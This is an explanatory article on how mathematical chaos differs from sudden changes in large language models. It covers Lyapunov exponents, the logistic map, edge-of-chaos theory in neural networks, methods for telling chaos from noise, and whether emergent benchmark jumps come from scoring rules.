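# Sudden changes in large AI models and how they differ from chaos

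## What chaos is and where a language model could have it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the program on a large body of writing. Most measures of a model change gradually as developers make it bigger or train it for longer, but some change abruptly. A model can lack a skill that the next larger model has. A short round of extra training can change how a model behaves on subjects that the training didn't cover. People often call such changes chaotic.

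In mathematics, chaos is bounded, non-repeating behaviour of a deterministic system in which tiny differences grow exponentially on average. Many sudden changes involve no chaos, and a chaotic system can run indefinitely without changing suddenly. The distinction matters in practice. If a change is chaotic, better measurement lets us predict it only a little further ahead. If it comes from a threshold, someone who tracks the right quantity may see it coming, and if it comes from how a test is scored, a different scoring rule removes it.

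### Systems, attractors and exponents

A dynamical system consists of a state, which is a list of numbers describing something at one moment, and a rule that turns the present state into a later one. A swinging pendulum's state is its angle and speed. A system is deterministic if a given state always leads to the same future. Time can be continuous, as it is for the pendulum, or advance in steps, as it does in a computer program. Mathematicians call a rule that advances the state in steps a map, and iterating a map means applying it repeatedly, each time to the previous result.

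Many systems, if left running, settle onto a set of states called an attractor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) distinguishes four kinds: a fixed point, a loop that repeats exactly, a loop with a regular pattern but no fixed period (the tides are the usual example), and an aperiodic attractor, on which the values have an intricate order but appear never to repeat. Chaos occurs on aperiodic attractors.

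A system can have several attractors, and all the starting states that lead to the same attractor form its basin. For example, a ball released near a mountain ridge can roll into the valley on either side, and moving its starting point by two millimetres can change which valley it ends in. This is sensitive dependence, meaning that a very small change at the start leads to a large difference later. But the ball's motion is not chaotic, because the ball comes to rest and stays there.

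Separating such cases from chaos requires the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate per step at which two nearby states separate or converge. If the starting gap is δ₀ and the exponent is λ, the gap after n steps is roughly δ₀ × e^(λn), as long as it remains small. The gap grows if the exponent is positive and shrinks if it is negative. The rate is an average because growth is usually uneven. In an example from the Stanford entry, five successive steps multiply an error by 4, 3, 1/3, 4 and 2. The error shrinks once but still ends up 32 times larger, which averages out to a doubling per step, or an exponent of ln 2 (about 0.69). A system whose state has many numbers has one exponent for each independent direction, and "the" exponent means the largest.

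A positive Lyapunov exponent is not enough to make a system chaotic. The rule "multiply by 1.1" separates any two starting values exponentially, but it also sends them off to infinity, so it is not chaotic. In chaotic motion, the rule pulls nearby states apart while keeping everything within a limited region, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls stretching and folding. The signs of the exponents reflect this combination. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a chaotic attractor in a continuous system with three variables has one positive exponent, one zero and one negative, whereas a fixed point has three negative ones.

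Hunt and Ott (2015), in *Defining Chaos*, discuss other cases that simple definitions misclassify. A repelling fixed point, such as a pencil balanced on its tip, has a positive exponent because any small tilt grows exponentially at first, but a single unstable resting place is hardly chaotic. In a shear map, nearby states drift apart by more than any fixed small amount, but only in proportion to time, so both exponents are zero. If a gap of one ten-billionth grows by its starting size at every step, it takes about a billion steps to reach 0.1, compared with thirty if it doubles at every step.

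Scientists and mathematicians still don't agree on a single definition of chaos. Hunt and Ott propose one based on a kind of entropy, partly so that it also covers systems under changing outside influence. Many mathematicians prefer a definition based on how trajectories fill the available space. Most scientists define chaos roughly as UC Santa Cruz's course note *Lyapunov exponents* does, as bounded dynamics with at least one positive Lyapunov exponent. This works well enough for attractors, as long as one remembers that the exponent describes a trajectory followed for infinite time with an infinitely small error, as Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues stress in *Predictability*. Any value measured on a real system is an estimate over a finite time, and getting a trustworthy estimate from data is a separate problem.

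### The logistic map

The standard small example is the logistic map:

xₙ₊₁ = r × xₙ × (1 − xₙ)

Here x is a number between 0 and 1, and r is a setting that stays fixed while the map runs. Biologists have used the map as a crude model of how an animal population changes from one year to the next. At r = 4, starting at 0.3 gives 0.84, then 0.5376, 0.9943, 0.0225, 0.0879 and 0.3208. The values stay between 0 and 1, and from almost every starting point they never settle into a cycle.

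At each step the map multiplies a small error by |4 − 8x|, the steepness of the curve at the current value. Over the six steps above, the factors are about 1.60, 2.72, 0.30, 3.95, 3.82 and 3.30. The third is below one because x was near the middle of the interval, where the curve is almost flat and errors shrink. The product of all six is about 65, close to the 64 that six doublings would give. The long-run average is exactly one doubling per step, and *On a generalization of the logistic map* gives the exponent as ln 2 for almost all starting values.

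The number follows from an exact solution that Stanisław Ulam and John von Neumann found, xₙ = sin²(2ⁿθ), where θ is the arcsine of the square root of x₀. Each step doubles the angle, and therefore doubles any error in it.

If two starting points differ by 10⁻¹⁰, the gap after thirty steps is about 10⁻¹⁰ × 2³⁰, or roughly 0.1, a tenth of the whole range. Beyond that point, knowing one trajectory is almost no help in predicting the other. A better instrument that cut the initial error a thousandfold, to 10⁻¹³, would extend the forecast by about ten steps, to around step forty, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

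Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, prove a general version for the exact solution. If the computer carries m decimal digits and the user needs k of them to be right, the forecast holds for (m − k) × log₂10 steps, or about 3.3 steps for every spare digit. The exact solution jumps straight to step n, but it does no better than iterating, because the computer has to round θ and the factor 2ⁿ magnifies the rounding error just as iteration would. The same logic holds for chaotic systems in general. Boffetta and colleagues give the time over which prediction works as about (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀), where Δ is the tolerable error and δ₀ is the initial error, so a more precise initial measurement extends this time only logarithmically.

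This limit applies to individual trajectories, and a chaotic system can still have quite precise statistics. Mathematicians know exactly how often the logistic map at r = 4 visits each part of the interval over a long run. Weather forecasters get useful probabilities for a chaotic atmosphere by running many simulations from slightly different starting conditions.

The map also shows how chaos can begin. For r between 1 and 3, the values settle on one fixed point. Just above 3 they alternate between two values, and from about 3.45 they cycle through four. Further doublings come at ever closer values of r until chaos sets in near r = 3.57. *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (Feng, Zhang and Lai, 2020) uses the same figure. Each of these changes is a bifurcation, which is a change in the kind of long-run behaviour when a setting of the system passes a critical value.

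### What chaos is not

Four other ideas often get mixed up with chaos.

- Randomness: a random process can go different ways from the same state, while a chaotic one always goes the same way from exactly the same state.
- Bifurcation: this is something that happens when someone changes a setting, whereas chaos is one of the kinds of behaviour that a system can show while the settings stay put.
- Phase transition: this is an abrupt change in the collective state of a large system at a critical value, sharper the larger the system, whereas chaos needs no crowd of parts and appears even in the one-variable logistic map.
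- Emergence: an emergent ability is an ability absent in smaller models and present in larger ones that the smaller models' trend did not predict, so the term describes a comparison between models and leaves the cause open.

The onset of chaos in the logistic map is a bifurcation. In a network of very many units, the onset of chaos can be both a bifurcation and a phase transition. Physicists usually locate a phase transition with an order parameter, a measured quantity that takes clearly different values on either side of the transition.

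### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. It first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of 896 numbers that represents the token. It then passes these lists through a stack of 24 layers. Each layer uses an operation called attention to mix in information from earlier tokens, then transforms the result. The list at a given token after a given layer is called a hidden state.

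After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To turn the logits into probabilities, the software divides each one by a number called the temperature, takes the exponential, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Low temperatures exaggerate the differences. If two tokens' logits differ by 1, the odds between them are about 2.7 to 1 at temperature 1 and about 22,000 to 1 at temperature 0.1. The gap between the two highest logits is the logit margin, and it determines how large a disturbance has to be before another token has the highest score.

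The software usually draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. Greedy decoding removes the randomness by always taking the most likely token. Either way, the software appends the token to the text and runs the model again. A less common method feeds back a soft token, the probability-weighted average of the token embeddings, instead of a single chosen token.

Training happens before any of this. In each training step, the software shows the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted the next tokens (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. A training run consists of many such steps. The random seed is a number that fixes the run's starting weights and the order of its data. In exact arithmetic, two runs with the same program, data and seed would end with identical weights.

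### Chaos in networks that nobody has trained

Physicists were studying chaos in neural networks long before language models existed. In 1988 Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers analysed a network of N units in which every unit influences every other through connections of random strength. The network is recurrent, meaning its activity continually feeds back into itself. Its main setting, the gain g, controls how strongly each unit responds to its input, and J is the overall strength of the connections. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) summarises the result, which is exact when N is infinite. If gJ is below 1, all activity dies away to zero. Above 1, the silent state becomes unstable and the network enters a chaotic phase with a positive exponent. According to *Efficient coding with chaotic neural networks* (2024), the chaos comes from the disorder in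 the wiring rather than from noise in the units.

In the original model, the exponent climbs gradually from zero as the gain passes its critical value. Pazó (2024), in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, changed only the shape of the units' response curve. When the curve is less steep around zero input than at nearby inputs, chaos appears suddenly, with an exponent already well above zero. The onset of chaos can therefore be gradual or sudden, so the abruptness of a change is not evidence for or against chaos.

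A layered network of the kind used today is different, since a signal passes through each layer once and then leaves. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, asked what happens to two similar inputs as they travel through many layers of random weights. They derived a stretch factor χ, the average amount by which one layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby signals:

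χ = σ² × the average of φ′(√q × z)²

Here σ² measures the spread of the random weights, φ′ is the slope of the units' response curve, q is the typical squared size of the signals deep in the network, and z is a random number from the standard bell curve. If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and the two inputs become more alike until the network can no longer tell them apart. If χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, and the inputs separate. With the common tanh response and no constant offsets, the border between the phases is at σ = 1, which corresponds to the critical gain. In simulations with 1,000 units per layer, the similarity between two inputs took about 20 layers to approach its final value.

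Poole and colleagues point out that the logarithm of χ is related to the Lyapunov exponent. They call the process transient chaos because it ends at the network's last layer. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) extends the comparison with physics by treating the border as a phase transition with its own order parameter.

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, calculated how many layers a signal can cross before the similarity between two inputs stops carrying information. On the ordered side this depth is −1/ln χ, which is about 9 layers at χ = 0.9, about 99 at χ = 0.99, and infinite at χ = 1. χ also governs the training signal, which shrinks towards zero as it travels backwards through the layers in the ordered phase and grows without limit in the chaotic one. When they trained fully connected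 networks of many depths on two standard sets of small images, training succeeded where the depth was not much greater than the predicted scale. Very deep networks of this type therefore have to start near the border between the two phases, called the edge of chaos.

All of this theory concerns networks with random weights, before training changes them. Feng and colleagues studied trained image classifiers. A classifier normally runs only once per picture, so they adjusted each network to make a late layer the same size as the input picture, then repeatedly fed that layer's output back in as a new picture. The simpler networks had their lowest error on unseen images when this loop was near the border between order and chaos. Two more advanced designs moved towards the border as their accuracy improved, although some very deep versions remained on the chaotic side. The finding is suggestive,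 but the loop exists only in the experiment, so any chaos in it plays no part in how the classifier labels a picture in normal use.

### Four directions in which a model can change

The classifier experiment suggests that any claim about chaos in a language model depends on what the rule is and whether anything applies it repeatedly. A model can change in four directions, and both differ for each.

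The first is depth, from layer to layer within a single pass, where small differences can grow. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, followed a small disturbance through the layers of a trained model with 1.5 billion weights. It grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank towards the end. Each layer has its own weights and so applies a different rule, but Hunt and Ott's definition of an exponent allows for rules that vary over time. However, the exponent is a long-run average, and the sequence stops after a few dozen layers with no natural way to continue it. One can therefore measure how much a disturbance grows from the first layer to the last, but not an exponent. Looped transformers are an exception because they send their hidden states through the same block of layers repeatedly, and can in principle do so indefinitely.

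Generated text is a much better candidate. The model runs with the same weights for every new token, and each output becomes part of the next input. This is iteration in the full sense, and Jaca and colleagues treat the sequence of hidden states at the newest token as a trajectory. With greedy decoding, however, what returns to the input is a token from a finite list. If the model also sees only a fixed number of recent tokens, it has finitely many possible states, and a deterministic rule on finitely many states must eventually repeat itself. (The same is true of the logistic map on a computer, which stores finitely many digits.) The repetition may take a very long time to appear, since Qwen2.5-0.5B has some 23 billion states even with a window of just two tokens. A more serious difficulty is that two different texts must differ by at least one token, so the difference between them cannot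 be infinitely small. Jaca and colleagues found that the effect of a tiny disturbance to the prompt's embeddings typically stays small in the hidden states while both copies produce the same words, then grows abruptly when one token differs.

Two changes to the set-up remove these complications. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, feeds back soft tokens, which can vary by any amount, and keeps the prompt and the fed-back window fixed. The model then becomes an ordinary map on a bounded set of states, and Lyapunov exponents exist in the strict sense. Jones says that ordinary generation, in which the text grows, is a different system. Random sampling at a temperature above zero also makes the process non-deterministic. Fixing the random draws in advance and giving both copies the same ones makes it deterministic again. Hunt and Ott handle outside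 influences in the same way, by asking how the system responds to one particular sequence of them.

Training is also iteration. The state is the full set of weights, plus any running averages the training software keeps, and the rule is one training step. In its simplest form, the step subtracts a small multiple of the slope of the loss from the old weights. Jones cites work on deep networks simplified enough to solve exactly, in which this rule goes through the same period doublings as the logistic map and ends in chaos when the step is too large. In a real run, each step uses fresh data, and developers usually change the step size along the way. With a fixed seed, however, the data arrive in the same order every time, so it makes sense to ask whether two runs with nearly identical starting weights separate exponentially. Training runs are finite, and only measurement can show how closely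 the separation resembles chaos while they last.

The fourth direction is model size, which involves no iteration. Developers train each model separately, rather than producing one with 7 billion weights by applying a rule to one with 3 billion. Jones ran the soft-token loop in fifteen models, from half a billion to 72 billion weights. Each model's loop is a dynamical system with its own exponents, but no exponent describes the change from one model to the next, because no state evolves as size increases. A jump on a graph of test scores against size therefore cannot itself be chaos. Much of the debate about emergent abilities is over whether such jumps are real thresholds or come from the scoring.

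Chaos could still affect the graph indirectly. Each point shows the result of a training run, and if training magnifies small differences, a different seed might have made that result noticeably higher or lower. With one run per size, an unlucky run followed by a lucky one at the next size would look like a jump. Training several models at each size with different seeds would show how much the results vary, although variation alone would not prove that chaos caused it.

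## How chaos is told apart from noise

Chaotic and noisy systems can produce similar records that fluctuate irregularly and are hard to forecast. They differ in where the irregularity comes from, as Bradley and Kantz (2015) explain in *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited*. In a deterministic system, two almost identical states have similar short-term futures, whereas in pure noise, similar futures would be a coincidence. The choice of test depends mainly on whether a researcher can restart the system from a chosen state. Anyone with a model's weights can do this, but someone with only a record of past values has to use weaker methods.

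### Running a twin

The most direct test follows two copies of the system:

1. Run the system until it has settled, and discard those steps.
2. Copy the state and shift the copy by a tiny distance ε, called the offset.
3. Advance both copies by one step and measure the new gap d.
4. Write down ln(d/ε).
5. Move the copy back along the line joining the two states until the gap is ε again, then return to step 3.

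The average of the logarithms estimates the largest Lyapunov exponent. Over the six logistic-map steps worked through earlier, the average is 0.70, close to the true value of ln 2.

The rescaling in the fifth step keeps the gap from growing as large as the space the system moves in. It also preserves the gap's direction, so over many steps the gap turns towards the direction in which it grows fastest.

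An exact version replaces the second copy with derivatives. The researcher follows an arrow, called a tangent vector, that represents an infinitely small gap. At each step, the program multiplies the arrow by the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each number in the next state responds to each number in the present one. It records the logarithm of the factor by which the arrow's length changed, then resets the length to one. For the logistic map, the Jacobian is the single number 4 − 8x. This version needs a smooth rule, but the researcher doesn't have to choose an offset. When Jones ran both versions on soft-token loops at 448 settings, the exponents agreed to within 0.0041.

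Averaging the logarithm of the largest stretch that the rule can produce at each step can greatly overestimate the exponent. In one of Jones's scans, this average had a median of 2.98 per step for chaotic loops and 2.57 for periodic ones, although the median exponent of the chaotic loops was only 0.30. The direction that stretches most at one step is usually not the one that stretches most at the next, so the average includes growth that no single disturbance undergoes.

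Since a positive exponent alone does not establish chaos, Jones labels a loop chaotic only if its exponent exceeds 0.001 and a search finds no cycle of up to 32 steps.

### When rounding looks like chaos

Computers round their results, and the two copies round differently. If the offset is smaller than the rounding errors, the twin method mistakes those errors for growth. Jones gives a simple formula for what it then measures:

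measured exponent ≈ max(λ, ln(√2 × σ/ε))

Here λ is the true exponent, σ is the size of the noise in each copy and ε is the offset. The factor √2 appears because the difference between two independent errors is typically √2 times as large as either one. At every step the noise pushes the copies about √2 × σ apart, and the method counts the jump from ε to that distance as growth. Rescaling then returns the distance to ε, so the same error occurs at the next step.

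Suppose that the true exponent is 0.1 and the noise is 10⁻⁷:

| Offset | ln(√2 × σ/ε) | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | −4.26 | 0.1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | −1.96 | 0.1 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.95 | 4.95 |

A periodic system with a negative exponent would also give a reading of 2.65 at an offset of 10⁻⁸. Once the offset is below the noise, each tenfold reduction adds about 2.3 to the reading, while the true exponent does not depend on the offset. Repeating the measurement at several offsets therefore exposes the error. If the offset is too large, the copies pass through noticeably different parts of the space, and the gap between them no longer behaves like a tiny one.

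Jones calls the formula a heuristic. Rounding can also hold the copies together, change the motion itself or push one copy into another basin. But the formula accounted for falsely positive exponents in early runs of a 70-billion-weight model, where one calculation near the end of the network used lower precision than the rest.

### Exponents from a record

Without access to the system, a researcher has to reconstruct its states from recorded measurements. The usual method, delay embedding, groups each value with several earlier ones and treats the group as the coordinates of a point. For example, one point might combine today's temperature with those of the previous two days. With unlimited noise-free data and enough delays, the reconstructed motion has the same structure as the original. Points that lie close together can then stand in for runs started from nearly the same state.

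Bradley and Kantz describe exponents estimated this way as unstable. The results depend heavily on the algorithm's settings and the record's length and noise, and the extra dimensions that the reconstruction adds produce spurious exponents. Bradley and Kantz would not trust an exponent computed from 100 data points for a five-dimensional system.

In *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992) found that their own, fairly standard estimator often gave positive Lyapunov exponents for artificial noise whose underlying rule shrinks differences. They called the estimator seriously flawed and left it out of their analysis.

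### Correlation dimension

In 1983 Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia proposed a way to measure the shape of an attractor instead. Take all pairs of points in the reconstructed space and let C(r) be the fraction of pairs that are closer together than r. For small r, this fraction often follows a power law:

C(r) ∝ r^D

The exponent D is the correlation dimension. If the points lie along a line, halving r halves the number of close pairs, so D is 1. If they fill a surface, halving r leaves a quarter of the pairs, so D is 2. For chaotic attractors, D is often not a whole number. Theiler and colleagues obtained about 1.2 from 8,192 points of the Hénon map, a chaotic rule with two variables.

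White noise, in which every value is independent of the others, fills a space of any dimension, so its estimated dimension keeps rising as the researcher adds delays. The estimate for a simple attractor levels off. Some researchers reversed this reasoning and took a low, stable dimension as proof of chaos.

Osborne and Provenzale (1989) showed in *Finite correlation dimension for stochastic systems with power-law spectra* that a finite correlation dimension does not prove a signal is chaotic. Coloured noise, which is random but has stronger slow fluctuations than fast ones, can produce one too. If the noise's power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^α, with α between 1 and 3, the estimated dimension levels off at 2/(α − 1). An α of 2 gives a dimension of 2, and an α of 2.5 gives 1.33, which looks like the fractional dimension of a chaotic attractor.

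Theiler (1991), in *Some comments on the correlation dimension of 1/f^α noise*, explains why. A chaotic trajectory keeps returning close to places it has been, and the pattern of these returns reveals the attractor's shape. Strongly coloured noise drifts and, with enough delays, hardly ever returns. Points that lie close together are then mostly close in time too, so D measures how crinkled the path is. Theiler recommends leaving out pairs of points separated by less than the time over which the signal stays correlated with itself, and using a record much longer than that. In pure coloured noise the correlation lasts about as long as the record, so no pairs remain and the method gives no dimension.

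In *Distinguishing between low-dimensional dynamics and randomness in measured time series*, Provenzale, Smith and colleagues (1992) tried two further checks on a random process and on the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection that is a standard example of chaos. With 4,000 points, the random process had an apparent dimension of about 2.5. When they replaced each value by its change since the previous one, the Lorenz estimate hardly changed, but the estimate for the random process no longer levelled off. They also pooled five independent runs, which is easy for anyone who can rerun a model. The Lorenz dimension stayed about the same, but the random process's dimension rose because separate random runs wander into different parts of the space.

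The method also needs a lot of data. Bradley and Kantz cite a suggested minimum of 42^D points, which is about 74,000 for three dimensions and 130 million for five. Even with that much data, the dimension is defined in the limit as r approaches zero, and any finite record has almost no pairs of points that close together. The Scholarpedia entry *Grassberger-Procaccia algorithm* therefore calls estimating the dimension an inherently ill-posed problem.

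### Recurrence plots

A recurrence plot shows when a system returns to earlier states. In *Recurrence Plots of Dynamical Systems*, Eckmann, Oliffson Kamphorst and Ruelle (1987) draw a square with time along both sides and put a dot at (i, j) whenever the state at time j is close to the state at time i.

On a recurrence plot, a periodic system produces long diagonal lines because it retraces the same path each time it returns to a state. Independent random values produce scattered dots. A chaotic system produces short diagonals because stretches of its trajectory that come close soon separate, and a larger Lyapunov exponent makes the diagonals shorter. For example, if two states of the logistic map at r = 4 start 0.001 apart and count as close up to 0.1, their line lasts about six or seven steps, since ln(100)/ln 2 is 6.6.

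Recurrence plots are particularly good at showing that a system is changing over time. Eckmann and colleagues added a slow drift to the Lorenz system, and the plot became paler away from the main diagonal. A plot of a laboratory recording showed slow oscillations that the original analysis had missed.

Diagonal lines in a recurrence plot are weaker evidence for chaos, because a slowly varying random signal also stays near an earlier value for several steps and so produces short diagonals. A common statistic, the share of dots that lie on diagonal lines, is called "determinism", but *Nonlinear analysis of bivariate data with cross recurrence plots* warns that it does not really measure whether a system is deterministic. Marwan (2010), in *How to avoid potential pitfalls in recurrence plot based data analysis*, cautions against assuming that the method works on any data. Jaca and colleagues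 used both recurrence plots and correlation dimension on a language model's hidden states.

### Surrogate data

Random data can give values of these statistics that look like signs of chaos, so it helps to compute the same statistics on random data that resemble the record. Theiler and colleagues use surrogate data for this comparison. Any record can be written as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase, which is the point in its cycle where it starts. To make a surrogate, a program keeps the strengths, draws new phases at random and adds the waves up again. The result has the same mean, variance and correlations over time as the original, but is otherwise random. A refined version of the method also preserves how often each value occurs.

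The researcher makes many surrogates, computes the same statistic for the record and for each of them, and calculates

significance = |value for the record − mean for the surrogates| / standard deviation of the surrogates

If the statistic follows a bell curve, a record that is just noise of this kind has about a 5% chance of producing a significance above 2.

Theiler and colleagues applied this method to the Mackey–Glass equation, which is known to be chaotic at the setting they used. When they took samples very close together in time, the estimated dimension levelled off at a low value, as it would for an attractor, but so did the surrogates' dimension, and the significance of the difference never exceeded 3. When they took samples thirty times further apart and ignored pairs close in time, the record differed greatly from its surrogates. The first result shows that a badly designed measurement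 can miss real chaos.

A significant difference between the data and its surrogates rules out a specific kind of noise. *The power of surrogate data testing with respect to non-stationarity* states the full hypothesis: a linear random process with Gaussian noise and unchanging statistics, possibly seen through a distorting but reversible measurement. Data can violate any part of this without being chaotic. Theiler and colleagues say that detecting nonlinearity is considerably easier than identifying chaos. Bradley and Kantz warn in particular about records whose statistics change over time, because the surrogates' statistics stay constant. A training run's loss curve falls for most of the run, so it would differ from its surrogates for that reason alone.

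### The 0–1 test

Georg Gottwald and Ian Melbourne devised a test that needs no reconstruction and gives a single number, close to 0 for regular motion and close to 1 for chaos. Gottwald and Melbourne (2009), in *On the Implementation of the 0–1 Test for Chaos*, start from a series of measurements φ(1), φ(2), …, φ(N), choose an angle c and compute

p(n) = Σ φ(j) cos(jc) and q(n) = Σ φ(j) sin(jc), with j running from 1 to n

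One can picture p and q as the position of a walker who turns by the same angle c before every step and walks a distance φ(j). If the measurements are regular, the walker's path stays within a limited area. If they are chaotic, the walker drifts about as if at random. The mean squared distance covered in n steps shows which it is:

M(n) = the average over j of [p(j + n) − p(j)]² + [q(j + n) − q(j)]²

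For regular motion M(n) stays bounded, and for chaos it grows in proportion to n. Gottwald and Melbourne subtract a known oscillating term from M(n), which makes any straight-line growth easier to see:

D(n) = M(n) − (mean of φ)² × (1 − cos nc)/(1 − cos c)

They then compute K, the correlation between D(n) and n, for n up to a tenth of the record's length. If the angle c happens to match a frequency in the data, the walker moves off in a straight line, so they repeat the calculation for about 100 random values of c between π/5 and 4π/5 and take the median K.

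Gottwald and Melbourne (2009) prove in *On the Validity of the 0-1 Test for Chaos* that, with unlimited data, the test's output, K, is 0 for periodic motion and for regular motion with no fixed period, and 1 for sufficiently chaotic motion. With finite data, K can be misleading. Just past the onset of chaos in the logistic map, K is only 0.027 with 2,000 points, although it rises as the record gets longer. Sampling too often can also make chaotic motion look regular. For the Lorenz system, K is near 0 with 100,000 points taken every 0.005 time units, but near 1 with just 5,000 points taken every 0.05.

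The test's most important limit is that it assumes a deterministic system. Random noise also makes the walker drift, and in Gottwald and Melbourne's formula for noisy data, both the dynamics and the noise produce straight-line growth. A researcher therefore cannot use a K near 1 to tell chaos from noise, and has to establish determinism separately. The test also gives no exponent, and *A New Test for Chaos*, the paper that introduced it, acknowledges this loss.

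### Short runs, saturation and long transients

A gap that grows for a few steps is weak evidence of chaos, because this can also happen in stable systems. For example, one stable rule turns the pair (x, y) into (0.5x + 10y, 0.5y). A gap of (0, 1) becomes (10, 0.5) after one step, a tenfold increase that would look like strong exponential growth to anyone who stopped there. After eight steps the gap is smaller than at the start, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. The Lyapunov exponent is ln 0.5, or about −0.69.

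A few steps are also too few to identify the kind of growth. Gaps of 1, 2 and 3 are hard to distinguish from 1, 2 and 4 in noisy measurements, but the first series could be growing in proportion to time and the second exponentially. Bradley and Kantz point out that neighbouring trajectories in a system driven by noise separate diffusively at first, roughly in proportion to the square root of time. Exponential growth appears as a straight line when the logarithm of the gap is plotted against time, and the line has to stay straight while the gap grows by several powers of ten.

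In a bounded space that line must eventually flatten, or saturate, because no gap can exceed the size of the space. In the earlier logistic-map example, the gap took about thirty steps to grow from 10⁻¹⁰. Fitting a line through sixty steps would give an exponent much too low, because half of them lie on the plateau. Reaching the plateau is weak evidence of chaos, since two balls that roll into different valleys also end up a fixed distance apart.

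Some systems behave chaotically for a long time and then settle into a cycle, which is called a long chaotic transient. Jones first labelled loops by discarding 300 steps and measuring the next 300, then ran 384 of the loops labelled chaotic for 100,000 steps. Of these, 65 settled into a cycle, the earliest after 600 steps and the latest after 97,500. The other 319 could still do so later. A simulation can therefore show only that a system was chaotic during the run, and showing that it stays chaotic forever requires a mathematical argument.

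### What a sound claim of chaos reports

- The state, the rule and everything held fixed, including any random draws, with a check that an exact rerun gives the same result.
- The largest exponent with its uncertainty, from several starting points and several offsets, and from derivatives where the rule is smooth.
- The numerical precision, and the size of the noise compared with the smallest offset.
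- The number of steps discarded and measured, and whether a much longer run gives the same answer.
- Evidence that the motion stays bounded, and the longest cycle that the search could have found.
- For a claim based only on a record, its length and sampling interval, the settings used to reconstruct the states, and the same statistics for surrogate data.

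## Benchmark scores that jump as models grow

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In a project called BIG-bench, 450 researchers compiled 204 tasks for language models. On most of them, larger models did steadily better, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). On others, scores stayed near zero as models grew, then jumped.

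As developers add weights, data and computing power, a model's loss falls along a smooth curve that researchers call a scaling law. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note that such curves hold over more than seven orders of magnitude, and contrast them with emergent abilities. The score for an emergent ability stays close to what guessing would give until the models reach a certain size, then rises well above it.

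The word "emergent" also has a broader meaning than the one at issue in the dispute over benchmarks. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, describes everything a network learns as emergent, because developers design only its structure and training method.

Three-digit addition is a typical example. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) cite a model with 6 billion weights that got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion that got 8%, and one with 175 billion that got 80%. Some techniques also help only in large models. Wei and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its intermediate steps, beat asking for the answer directly only in models with at least about 100 billion weights.

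When scores stay flat as models grow, people can also misjudge the cause. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, did no better than chance on a test of word meaning called Word in Context, even with 175 billion weights. Its developers suspected that the model's basic design was at fault. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later beat chance without the design change they had proposed.

The same ability can appear at different sizes in different models. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-bench tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Better training data may be part of the reason.

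BIG-bench's developers also proposed a measure of how abrupt an improvement is, called breakthroughness:

breakthroughness = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median squared change from one model size to the next)

The measure is negative if the model with the highest score is smaller than the model with the lowest score. In an example from Berti and colleagues, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Dividing the range of 85 points by the median change of 10 points gives 8.5. The measure depends heavily on which models researchers include. Scores of 1%, 2%, 1%, 2% and 80% give 79, because most of the changes are only one point. Adding small models that fail completely can therefore raise the measure, even if the larger models' scores stay the same.

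### How smooth progress can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. They start by assuming that the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of weights N:

loss = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. That probability is therefore

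p = e^(−loss)

and it rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose that a correct answer consists of L tokens and the benchmark uses exact match, a rule that gives a point only if every token is right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, then

exact-match score ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, the numbers are:

| Chance of getting one token right (p) | Exact-match score (p¹⁰) | Average number of wrong tokens |
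|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The largest improvement in p, from 0.6 to 0.8, adds only 10 percentage points to the exact-match score, while the smaller improvement from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 49. Raising p by one percentage point adds about 0.1 points of exact match near p = 0.6 and about 6 near p = 0.95. The number of wrong tokens, by contrast, falls in proportion to the improvement in p.

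Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes are not independent. If mistakes cluster in the same answers, the exact-match score is higher than the formula gives, and the curve is less steep.

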